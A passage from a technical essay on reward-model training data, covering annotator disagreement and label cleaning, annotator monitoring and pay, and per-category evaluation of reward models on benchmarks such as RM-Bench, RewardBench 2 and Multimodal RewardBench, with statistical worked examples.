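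Some evidence supports them. A Llama 3 model trained on about 10,000 filtered pairs from HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, compared with 73.9% for one trained on Anthropic-HH, an older and much larger dataset. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and guidelines, so the filtering may explain only part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' results offer more direct support. Their Bradley-Terry models picked the preferred answer slightly less often when trained on every vote than on majority labels (64.8% against 66.3% on MultiPref, and 67.8% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2). These differences are too small to prove that the extra votes do harm, but they don't show a benefit.

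The defence is convincing for disagreements caused by mistakes. It is weaker for real differences in preference, because a divided pair shows that neither answer should get a much higher score. A developer who drops all such pairs withholds that information from the reward model. Three researchers worked on both *Diverging Preferences* and HelpSteer3-Preference, and the two papers are compatible if the developer filters the training labels but publishes the individual judgements.

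### Eight reward models against the original label

Anthropic-HH has only one label per pair, so its conflicts are harder to find. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the human labels against eight high-scoring reward models. On 7.1% of the pairs, none of the models agreed with the human label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did.

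The researchers then had three members of their own lab relabel 160 pairs and explain their choices. The form offered two options that the original annotators did not have, "both are good" and "both are bad". From the labels and notes, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliable labels. The columns show three kinds of problem cases, each adding up to 100%:

| Source | All eight models and the new annotators reject the label | Both answers bad | New annotators disagree |
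|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake in the original label | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one clear mistake, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities, but the original annotator chose an answer that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. A typical subjective request asks for travel tips, and one answer recommends shopping while the other recommends a zoo. Annotators have different thresholds when both notice the same flaw but only one minds it.

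The right-hand column fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that clear mistakes are rarely the reason when several people disagree about the same pair. The bottom two rows add cases where annotators must choose between two bad answers, such as two sets of tips for cheating in an exam. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend a "both are bad" option.

They also cleaned the dataset automatically by reversing every label that all eight models disagreed with and removing the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label. They kept the rest, including most of the subjective cases. A language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data in 77% of comparisons on 100 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

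This result warrants caution because no people took part in the comparison and GPT-4o may share preferences with the eight reward models. If all of these models favor detailed answers, they will unanimously oppose an annotator who sensibly chose a short one, and the cleaning will reverse a correct label. Even among the opposed labels that the new annotators also rejected, 36% were not clear mistakes. Sending such labels back to a person would be safer, and Yeh and colleagues suggest this for future data collection.

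### Checking and paying annotators

Developers can also try to prevent careless labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the others. Let $p$ be the share of careful people who prefer answer A, and $\eta$ the share of pairs that this annotator treats carefully. Then

$$P(\text{annotator chooses A}) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

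If 90% of careful people prefer A, an annotator who is careful half the time and guesses otherwise will choose A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. A fully careful annotator would also choose A with 70% probability on a pair where only 70% of people prefer it, so carelessness and real disagreement again produce the same result.

Companies usually check annotators against an expert. Liu and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preferences, because a careful annotator may simply disagree with the expert. Suppose every careful person, including the expert, has a 70% chance of preferring A in each pair. A careful annotator then matches the expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a coin-tosser matches 50% of the time. The company would need to check about 240 pairs to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of passing a coin-tosser and an 80% chance of recognising a careful annotator.

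Liu and colleagues instead propose monitoring how consistently annotators repeat their own choices. If a careful annotator repeats their choice 90% of the time, about ten repeated pairs are enough to distinguish them from someone choosing at random. Like any consistency check, this misses annotators who are consistently wrong.

The check can then determine pay. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the measured quality. They calculate how far each falls short of an ideal arrangement in which the company can observe quality directly. With $n$ checks, each carrying an amount of information $\mathcal{I}$ about quality, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

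$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,n \log n}} \;\text{ for the fixed bonus,} \qquad \frac{1}{\mathcal{I}\,n} \;\text{ for steadily rising pay.}$$

Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size under the fixed bonus and to 25% under rising pay. No contract can reduce the shortfall at a faster rate than rising pay does. These are theoretical results for large numbers of checks, and they assume that the measure reflects care. If pay depends on agreement with an expert or with colleagues, annotators have a reason to guess what others will choose, which would hide real disagreement instead of reducing error.

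### Choosing a remedy

Once conflicting labels exist, the best response depends on their cause:

| Remedy | After a mistake | With an unclear prompt | With a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Corrects the label, if the checker knows the answer | Replaces one guess with another | Replaces one person's taste with another's |
| Discard | Loses a usable pair | Leaves out a common kind of prompt | Hides that opinions differ |
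| Give less weight | Limits the damage | Limits the effect of a wrong guess | Weakens a valid signal |
| Keep the distribution of votes | Treats the mistake as an opinion | Mixes the readings | Represents both sides |
| Record a reason | Makes the mistake easier to spot | Can reveal the reading | Can reveal the preference |

Weighting is easy to add to an existing reward model. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair by the size of the preference, from 1 to 3, which raised the score on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%. But this method depends on accurate labels. The split of −2, −1, 1, 2, 2, which the rule records as a 2, would count twice as much as a slight but unanimous preference. Weighting annotators by their consistency could unfairly penalize those who handle many subjective tasks. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent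 Human Feedback* (2026) notes that inconsistent feedback is particularly common in such tasks.

Keeping the distribution only helps if the reward model can represent it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for the score of each answer. The difference between two scores then also has a mean and a spread. The model predicts a tie if the difference is below 0.5, a slight preference from 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong preference above that. Here are two invented pairs in which the average difference is zero:

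| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference for either answer | Strong preference for either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79% | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would give a probability of 0.5 both to two equally good answers and to two that divide people. The new model can tell these cases apart. On MultiPref, it picked the winner as well as the ordinary model did, and it ranked a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. That is too low to decide which pairs to drop, but it may be enough to decide which prompts a person should look at first. The researchers also used a related model to rank the prompts in WildBench by how divisive they were. Among the top 50, they found 21 conflicts over whether to refuse and 8 unclear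 prompts.

Recording a reason is the only one of these remedies that addresses the cause directly. The annotator could choose among "the other answer contains an error", "this answer fits what I think the user meant" and "I prefer its style", with a line of text for details. To save money, a developer could ask only about divided pairs. If 39% of 10,000 pairs were divided, as in MultiPref, and each pair had four annotators, they would need to give 15,600 reasons, which would take about 43 hours at ten seconds each. But they would have to explain a choice they may no longer remember. HelpSteer3-Preference avoids this by asking for a short justification with every comparison, so a developer can read why two people preferred the first answer before the rule removes their judgements.

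## Finding where a reward model errs, category by category

Category labels can help to answer two questions that are easy to confuse: which kinds of prompt the generator handles badly, and on which kinds of prompt the reward model disagrees with people about the better output. Here are invented results for two of ImageReward's categories:

| Category | Average rating that people give the images | Share of pairs in which the reward model picks the image people prefer | What needs work |
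|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 3.1 out of 7 | 72% | The generator |
| Plants | 5.6 out of 7 | 56% | The reward model |

The images for Abstract prompts are poor, but the reward model ranks them in roughly the right order. Most plant images are attractive, yet the reward model does little better than chance at picking the more attractive of two. Annotators' ratings are enough to identify the generator's weak categories, but finding where the reward model errs requires running it on the same images and comparing its choices with the annotators'.

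### Faults in the generated images

The category results Xu and colleagues publish with ImageReward concern the generator. Of the 8,878 prompts, 3,360 fall under People, 2,407 under Arts, 1,189 under Outdoor Scenes, 831 under Artifacts and 413 under Animals. The other seven categories contain the remaining 678.

Images for Abstract prompts scored lowest on alignment, fidelity and overall quality, and images of plants and of indoor and outdoor scenes scored highest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the generator, Stable Diffusion, does poorly on prompts that name no concrete object. They also write that People had the lowest fidelity score, so it is unclear which category ranked last on that measure.

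Malformed bodies were the most common fault. They affected 21.14% of images on average and were most frequent in People and Arts. Repeated generation affected 3.16%, mostly in World Knowledge, People, Arts and Vehicles. It was rare in categories such as Food and Indoor Scenes, where the number of objects seldom matters. Blurred images were most common in Abstract.

These rates partly reflect what the images contain. If 90% of the images for People prompts show a body and only 30% of those for Outdoor Scenes do, a generator that draws a quarter of all bodies badly would have a fault rate of 22.5% in People and 7.5% in Outdoor Scenes, even though it is equally bad at bodies in both. Xu and colleagues also found that scores generally rose with the share of phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed" in the prompt. If such phrases are more common in one category than in another, they could explain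 some of the difference in scores.

None of these figures shows where ImageReward ranks images wrongly. Xu and colleagues report its accuracy only as an overall figure, 65.14%, measured on 466 prompts with 6,399 comparisons.

### Measuring accuracy in each slice

A developer who has category labels can compute accuracy separately for each slice, the part of the test set that falls in one category. The whole procedure has seven steps:

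1. Hold out whole prompts before training, together with all their outputs.
2. Have the reward model score the outputs, and compute for each slice how often it gives the higher score to the output the annotator preferred.
3. Calculate an interval for each slice that allows for several pairs coming from the same prompt.
4. Compare the accuracy with how often two people agree in the same slice.
5. Read the errors in the weakest slices, along with some pairs that the model got right.
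6. Form a hypothesis about what causes the errors.
7. Test the hypothesis on new prompts.

Holding out prompts prevents the model from being tested on outputs it has already seen. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench, a test set for models that judge answers about images, also appear in the training set RLAIF-V. Models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, while models that had never seen them scored 60% to 64%. On the other 921 pairs, the lead of the models trained on RLAIF-V disappeared. If such an overlap is concentrated in one category, the model will seem better in that category than it is.

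The interval depends mainly on the number of prompts. If a slice contains $n$ independent trials and the accuracy is $a$, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

Suppose ImageReward's 466 test prompts have the same mix of categories as the whole dataset, and that accuracy is 65% in each. Every prompt has about 14 pairs:

| Category | Expected test prompts | Margin if each prompt is one trial | Margin if each pair is one trial |
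|---|---|---|---|
| People | 176 | ±7 points | ±2 points |
| Arts | 126 | ±8 | ±2 |
| Outdoor Scenes | 62 | ±12 | ±3 |
| Artifacts | 44 | ±14 | ±4 |
| Animals | 22 | ±20 | ±5 |
| Each of the other seven | About 5 | Over ±40 | ±11 |

Treating each pair as a trial makes the margins too small, because all the pairs for one prompt come from a single annotator's ranking. Treating each prompt as a single trial is too cautious, because the average of 14 pairs is steadier than one pair. The truth lies in between and depends on how strongly the results for the same prompt are correlated. With $m$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$, the slice is worth

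$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. If the correlation is 0.1, the 302 pairs under Animals are worth about 133, and the margin is 8 points.

The bootstrap estimates the margin by resampling, so developers don't have to know the correlation. For Animals, a program draws 22 prompts at random from the 22 in the slice, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy on all their pairs. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. No method gives a useful interval for a category with only five prompts, so the developer has to add more prompts or merge the category with another.

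### Prompts in the wrong slice

Annotators sometimes disagree about a prompt's category, as with the portrait of a man who looks like a bulldog. Such errors make the slices look more alike than they are. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 20% of pairs in one category and 40% in another of the same size, and annotators swap 15% of the prompts between them. The measured error rates are then

$$0.85 \times 20\% + 0.15 \times 40\% = 23\%, \qquad 0.85 \times 40\% + 0.15 \times 20\% = 37\%.$$

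The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14 if the swapped prompts are no harder to judge than the rest. Prompts that are difficult to classify may also be difficult to judge, in which case both error rates could change in other ways.

The effect is much worse when one category is small. If the 176 People prompts have a true error rate of 20% and the 22 Animals prompts have a rate of 40%, and 15% of each are again moved to the other category, Animals will contain about 26 People prompts and 19 genuine Animals prompts. The measured error rate for Animals drops to 28%, while the rate for People stays at about 20%. The gap between them shrinks by more than half, and many of the errors under Animals will be portraits.

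### The limit that human disagreement sets

A reward model cannot match every label if people disagree among themselves. Two of ImageReward's annotators preferred the same image 65.3% of the time, from which one can estimate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular image in a pair. Two annotators agree if both choose it or both choose the other one. If they judge independently and never call a tie, then

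$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.653 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.653 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.777.$$

A perfect reward model would always pick the more popular image, and so match a single annotator's label 77.7% of the time. But this assumes that opinion divides in the same way on every pair. An uneven division can produce the same agreement and leave less room for the model:

| How opinion divides | Agreement between two annotators | Best possible accuracy |
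|---|---|---|
| 77.7% prefer the same image in every pair | 65.3% | 77.7% |
| Everyone agrees on 30.6% of pairs, and the rest split evenly | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Real pairs probably lie between these extremes, so the limit is at most 77.7%. ImageReward's 65.14% might be more than 12 points below the limit, or almost as good as the labels allow.

The comparison is also rough because the two figures come from different prompts. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 40 prompts with 778 pairs, but took the 466 test prompts from annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers. These annotators may also agree more with each other, which would raise the limit. On the 40 prompts, ImageReward matched an annotator 65.3% of the time, as often as a second annotator did.

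Agreement can differ between categories, and so can the limit. Here are two invented slices:

| Category | Agreement between two people | Upper limit on accuracy | Reward model's accuracy | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 80% | 88.7% | 70% | 19 points |
| Abstract | 60% | 72.4% | 66% | 6 points |

There is more to gain in Vehicles than in Abstract, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would start with Abstract. Forty prompts across twelve categories are far too few for this comparison. Having a second person judge the test prompts in every category would fix this, and it costs much less than annotating the training data twice.

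### From a weak slice to a defect

Even a large gap between the accuracy and its limit doesn't prove that the reward model has a weakness in that subject. A low score can have several other explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Annotators guess between two abstract paintings | Have several people judge a sample of the pairs |
| Harder pairs | The two outputs in this slice are almost identical | Compare slices on pairs of similar difficulty, or several models on the same slice |
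| Output style | The worse answer is usually longer | Compare answers of the same length and format |
| Input format | The test joins the prompt and the answer, which the model saw separately in training | Score the same pairs in both formats |
| Too few prompts | The slice has 22 prompts | Calculate the interval, then add prompts |
| Many slices tried | The slice is the worst of twelve | Test it again on new prompts |

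Input format can substantially affect a reward model's score in a category. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* normally presents the prompt as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's, as in training. When both went into a single user message, some reward models' scores fell by 2 to 3 points on reasoning tasks, and by 5 to 9 points on reasoning tasks with text-only answers. Someone who saw only the lower scores might mistake the effect of the format for a weakness in reasoning.

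A 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of categories checked. If a reward model is equally accurate in twelve categories, the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. A stricter threshold prevents most false alarms but widens the margins by almost half, to about 10 points for People and 29 for Animals. It is usually better to treat the lowest-scoring category as a suspected weakness and test it on fresh prompts. Its accuracy will often rise a little on the second test, because it came last partly through bad luck.

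Reading the errors can suggest what to test. Suppose the reward model does badly on Animals, and in many of the errors it gave the higher score to a glossy picture of a dog with five legs. The developer should also read pairs that the model got right. If glossy pictures are just as common among those, gloss is a poor explanation, and a reasonable hypothesis is that the number of legs doesn't affect the model's score.

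To test it, the developer can collect pairs of images that differ only in the number of legs, and other pairs that differ only in sharpness. With one pair per prompt, the developer needs about 170 prompts of each kind for an 80% chance of distinguishing 50% accuracy from 65%. Pairs showing a four-legged chair and a five-legged chair would also help. If the model fails on those too, its problem is counting, and the labeled category is only where that problem was easiest to see.

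### When the wrong answer has the better style

Benchmarks for reward models often publish results by category, and they show how much the explanation can matter. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, wrote pairs for 1,327 prompts in four domains. The table gives the accuracy of the reward model that came first overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the worse answer | Accuracy |
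|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | A factual error that the researchers had a model insert | 69.5% |
| Maths | 529 | The final result | 60.6% |
| Code | 228 | The program fails its tests | 54.5% |
| Safety | 441 | It gives harmful help or refuses a harmless request | 95.7% |

The model's accuracy in Code is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, which makes Code look like its main weakness, but it did slightly worse in Maths when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Each answer exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and in three of them the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. On these hard comparisons, the model scored 28.4% in Maths and 30.7% in Code, both well below chance.

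The domain score averages the easy, normal and hard comparisons, so the model must have averaged 76.7% in Maths and 66.4% in Code on the easy and normal ones. Style therefore explains most of its low score in Maths. Style also explains much of its low score in Code, but there the model was still wrong on a third of the comparisons where style did not favour the wrong answer.

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct seems to have the opposite bias, favouring short, plain answers. It scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones across all domains. Giving both answers the same style doesn't entirely remove the effect of length. In Chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, because the inserted errors tend to add words.

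Counting nine comparisons per prompt also makes the benchmark look larger than it is. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training reward models that reason in words, counts 2,052 comparisons in Code. If they were independent, the margin of error for an accuracy of 54.5% would be about 2 points. Treating each of the 228 prompts as one trial raises the margin to 6.5 points, and the interval then includes 50%.

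Reward models have improved much since then. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 92.8% on RM-Bench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a successor of the same size. It gives no scores by domain, but if the overall score is again the plain average of four domains, each must be at least 4 × 92.8 − 300 = 71.2%, even with perfect scores in the other three. By the same reasoning, the model's accuracy on hard comparisons must be at least 78.4%, compared with 46.6% for the older model. Near-random accuracy in Code and a strong bias towards elaborate answers are therefore no longer typical of the best reward models on this test.

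### When one category has harder pairs

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, present one right answer with three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Five of the six categories work this way. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether a model scores all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one. Here are the results of three well-known models:

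| Category | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3% | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Maths | 183 | 77.6% | 89.8% | 74.9% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |

Precise instruction following is the weakest category for all 21 models that Malik and colleagues list, with scores from 35.0% to 66.3%. Noisy labels probably aren't the cause, because a program checks whether each answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. Chance errors by a single model can't explain a result shared by all 21. However, the models were all tested on the same 160 prompts, so unusually difficult prompts would lower every score.

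The way the researchers produced the wrong answers probably matters more. For precise instructions, a wrong answer can be excellent apart from one forbidden letter. For Focus, the wrong answers respond to a version of the user's prompt that a language model slightly altered, so they miss the point of the original. Skywork's model was 98.4% accurate on Focus and 66.3% accurate on precise instructions, but this doesn't mean that in ordinary use it is better at recognising relevance than at checking instructions.

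Comparing several models within a category avoids this problem, since they are all tested on the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points ahead of Skywork's model in Maths and 18 points behind it in Focus. Differences in difficulty between the categories can't produce that reversal. Claude Opus 4 has its lowest score, 41.9%, on precise instructions, but the stronger evidence of a specific weakness is that it scores 24 points below Skywork's model there.

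These figures date from 2025. *Skill-RM* reports overall scores of 85.0% for its own method with the language model Qwen3.5-27B and 84.1% for Skywork's model. The top score in its comparison is therefore barely higher than a year earlier.

Developers who want to improve a model on one category need separate prompts for exploring and for testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 prompts from each category of RewardBench 2 except Ties to develop instructions for a judge model, and tests on the rest. This avoids fitting the instructions to the test prompts, but leaves only 60 prompts for testing precise instruction following. At an accuracy of 66%, the margin of error is about 12 points, so a real improvement of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

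### When a category combines opposite results

A category score can also be an average of two very different abilities. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, lists the two parts of RM-Bench's Safety domain separately. In 284 prompts, the request is harmful and the model should prefer a refusal. In the other 157, the request only sounds harmful, as when someone asks how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the model should prefer a helpful answer. A reward model that always preferred refusals would be right on 64% of these prompts, better than guessing, without having learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

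Yasunaga and colleagues publish a finer breakdown for Multimodal RewardBench, with models from late 2024:

| Category | Pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | 62.6% | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| General preference | 654 | 67.8% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Knowledge | 630 | 73.9% | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| Maths | 514 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 50.6% |
| Coding | 582 | 65.1% | 55.5% | 51.7% |
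| Bias | 508 | 76.8% | 94.5% | 20.9% |
| Toxicity | 500 | 60.6% | 58.2% | 50.4% |
| Short questions about images | 1,200 | 85.6% | 87.2% | 55.8% |

Combining Bias and Toxicity into one Safety category would give Gemini an accuracy of 76% and Llama 36%, but would hide how much each model's results differed between the two. Gemini almost always recognised that a photo doesn't show whether somebody is rich or poor, but did little better than chance at recognising hateful memes. Llama performed at about chance on the memes, and on the photos it chose the unfounded judgement in 79% of pairs. An accuracy far below 50% indicates a consistent preference for the wrong answer, which is a more specific problem than a lack of knowledge.

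The high scores for short questions are again partly due to the pairs, because the wrong answer is another option or number. For general correctness, the model has to find an error somewhere in one of two long answers. Human agreement for each category could help to separate these explanations, but Yasunaga and colleagues report only overall agreement. They also dropped pairs on which annotators reached no clear preference, so the preference slice is easier than a random sample of such pairs.

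Overall scores change when a category is missing. Yasunaga and colleagues could not release the 500 meme pairs because of the memes' licence, so later researchers test on the other 4,711. Without the memes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score rises from 72.0% to 73.2%. The successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, covers generating and editing images as well as reasoning. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports average scores across the benchmark's four tasks of 59.7% for GPT-4o and 64.6% for a model with 32 billion parameters.

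### Prompts with one right answer and prompts with several

Categories can also separate objective prompts from subjective ones. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators sorted 150 pairs from six preference datasets by whether the prompt has one correct answer or several. They then estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged the estimates. With these averages, the reward model's target is the share of people who would prefer each response instead of a single winner.

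The reward model was a widely downloaded one based on the language model DeBERTa-V3. Its predictions had a correlation with the human estimates of 0.80 on the 44 pairs with a single correct answer and 0.57 on the 106 pairs with several correct answers. With this many pairs, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

Correlations can be misleading here because they fall when the values being predicted lie close together. If most estimates for subjective prompts are near five out of ten, even a good model will have a low correlation. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore also report the average distance between the prediction and the human estimate. It was 16 percentage points for prompts with a single correct answer and 26 for those with several, so the model was further off on subjective prompts.

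The source of the prompts explains part of the gap. The reward model had trained on four of the six datasets:

| | Single correct answer | Several correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets used in training | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| New datasets | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Subjective prompts made up about 66% of the pairs from familiar datasets and 80% of those from new ones, so the overall gap of 0.23 mixes the effects of subjectivity and unfamiliar data. (The published sizes of two subgroups appear to be swapped, since the totals add up only if they are exchanged.) Within the familiar datasets, the gap is 0.14, which could be due to chance. The 0.69 for new datasets comes from only ten pairs, and the true correlation could be between about 0.1 and 0.9.

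One plausible cause is that ordinary training treats every winner alike, whether the vote would have been ten to nil or six to four. Padmakumar and colleagues tried to correct this by having the language model Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times. If $k$ of the $n$ judgements favour the first response, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big).$$

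If nine out of ten judgements favour the same response, the margin is 0.8, and if six do, it is 0.2. The reward model therefore has to score the two responses further apart when the judgements are nearly unanimous. With this change, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on subjective prompts and stayed at 0.80 on objective ones.

The improvement is small, and the human estimates may also be off, because three people guessing what ten would choose may share the same wrong idea of popular taste. Asking ten people for their own choice on each of the 150 pairs would take 1,500 judgements, which is a modest number for a test set.

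### Whether the weakness matters, and where it comes from

A reward model's weakness in one category is worth fixing if it leads to worse outputs. To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict output quality, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The overall score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Accuracy in the Maths category predicted quality particularly well on mathematics and programming tasks, so a low Maths score matters to a developer who wants to select answers in those areas.

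The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same generator with 17 different reward models. Those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark led to similarly good generators if they were built on a language model from the generator's family and had trained on similar prompts. Reward models that did not meet these conditions often gave poor results despite high scores. A few points of accuracy in one category may therefore matter less than whether the reward model suits the generator.

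The cause of a weakness also differs between categories. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, preference data from the company Skywork helped most with Focus and Safety, and data from the Tulu project helped most with Factuality. In Maths, the choice of data made no consistent difference, but reward models built on Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, beat those built on Llama models ten times the size, probably because Qwen was already good at mathematics. A developer whose reward model is weak in Maths might gain more from a different starting model than from thousands of new annotations.

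## Categories assigned or discovered by models

Testing a reward model category by category requires a label on every prompt, and it reveals weaknesses only in categories that someone thought of. Language models can help with both problems. A developer can have a model apply a fixed list of labels to millions of prompts, or run an algorithm over existing preference data to discover features that nobody listed in advance.

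Suppose a user asks for a weekend trip for their elderly parents. Answer A recommends a well-known spa town and gives hotel prices. Answer B recommends a remote lodge and explains how it saves energy. The two approaches would describe this invented pair differently:

| | Fixed labels, applied by a language model | Features discovered in the data |
|---|---|---|
| What they mainly describe | The prompt and what a good answer needs | How the two answers differ |
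| Example | Advice seeking; subjective | Only B emphasises sustainability |
| What a human category menu cannot offer | A guideline written for this one item, at a scale people could not manage | A difference that nobody thought to ask about |
| Main weakness | They miss whatever the list leaves out | They may predict choices without causing them |

### Five attributes for every pair

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. In the first stage, which covered up to a million pairs, language models wrote five attributes for each pair. For the weekend trip, they might look like this:

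| Attribute | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Task category | Advice seeking |
| Objectivity | Subjective |
| Controversiality | Low |
| Desired attributes | Specific, practical, suitable for older travellers |
| Annotation guideline | Prefer the answer that makes the journey easy and gives enough detail to book |

The first three attributes make it possible to sample different kinds of pairs. Whoever judges the pair can use the last two to decide what to look for. People then verified and edited the attributes for a "gold" set and chose the better answer in each pair. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set for training.

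The annotators had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it. They could also consult language models on other questions, but had to make the judgement themselves. Objective pairs with low controversiality came first. If an annotator could not tell which answer was better, the pair was excluded. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each annotation took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

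People checked 500 random items to test the attributes. They accepted the model's category for 96.2% of the items, its controversiality level for 90.6% and its objectivity label for 87.4%. They rated the desired attributes 4.52 out of 5 and the guidelines 4.03.

These rates are less impressive given how common some labels are. About 75% of pairs are labeled "objective", so a program that gave every pair that label would be right about three quarters of the time. Rare categories are a bigger problem. Only 0.44% of prompts fall under Data analysis, so a sample of 500 would contain about two of them. If 3.8% of all category labels are wrong and a tenth of those errors are prompts mislabeled as Data analysis, they would make up most of the category. Developers should have people check the prompts in a category this small before testing a reward model on it.

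### When the label steers the person who checks it

A person who reads the guideline "make the journey easy" before comparing the two trips will probably choose the spa town, though they might have preferred the lodge without it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people construct preferences from contextual cues, and a guideline on the screen is a strong cue.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the attributes and tools helped. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs, with more assistance each time, and the researchers trained a reward model on each result:

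| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The five attributes as well | 72.1 | 0.7 |
| Search engines and language models as well | 74.2 | 2.1 |

The tools made a clearer difference than the attributes. The attributes added 0.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before this experiment.

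A second test compared several methods with the labels in the gold set:

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The natural explanation for objective pairs is that tools help people find the right answer, but subjective pairs may not have one. The gold labels came from people who followed the attributes, so a method that uses the same guidance should match those labels more often, even if it is no better at predicting what users want.

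Liu and colleagues reply that structure makes annotation more consistent and that a person always makes the final judgement. They also acknowledge that their protocol gives annotators less freedom than usual and may fail to capture minority preferences. Starting with objective pairs limits these problems, because facts such as whether a program runs don't depend on the guideline. Researchers could test the guideline's influence by recording annotators' choices on a few hundred subjective pairs, showing them the guideline, and letting them choose again. If many switch to the answer the guideline favours, the labels partly reflect the language model's preferences.

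### Fetching pairs like the ones the model gets wrong

The attributes also help to decide which pairs to label next. Slice accuracy tells a developer that a reward model is weak in a named category, while the method of Liu and colleagues looks for pairs that resemble individual errors:

1. The current reward model scores both answers in every gold pair. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the answer that people chose.
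2. A search program turns the prompt and its attributes into a vector, and fetches the $k$ most similar pairs from a pool of unverified ones.
3. For each fetched pair, a second search finds similar gold pairs, which go into the instructions for a group of language models as examples.
4. Each language model judges the fetched pair several times. The researchers combine the judgements within each model and then across models.
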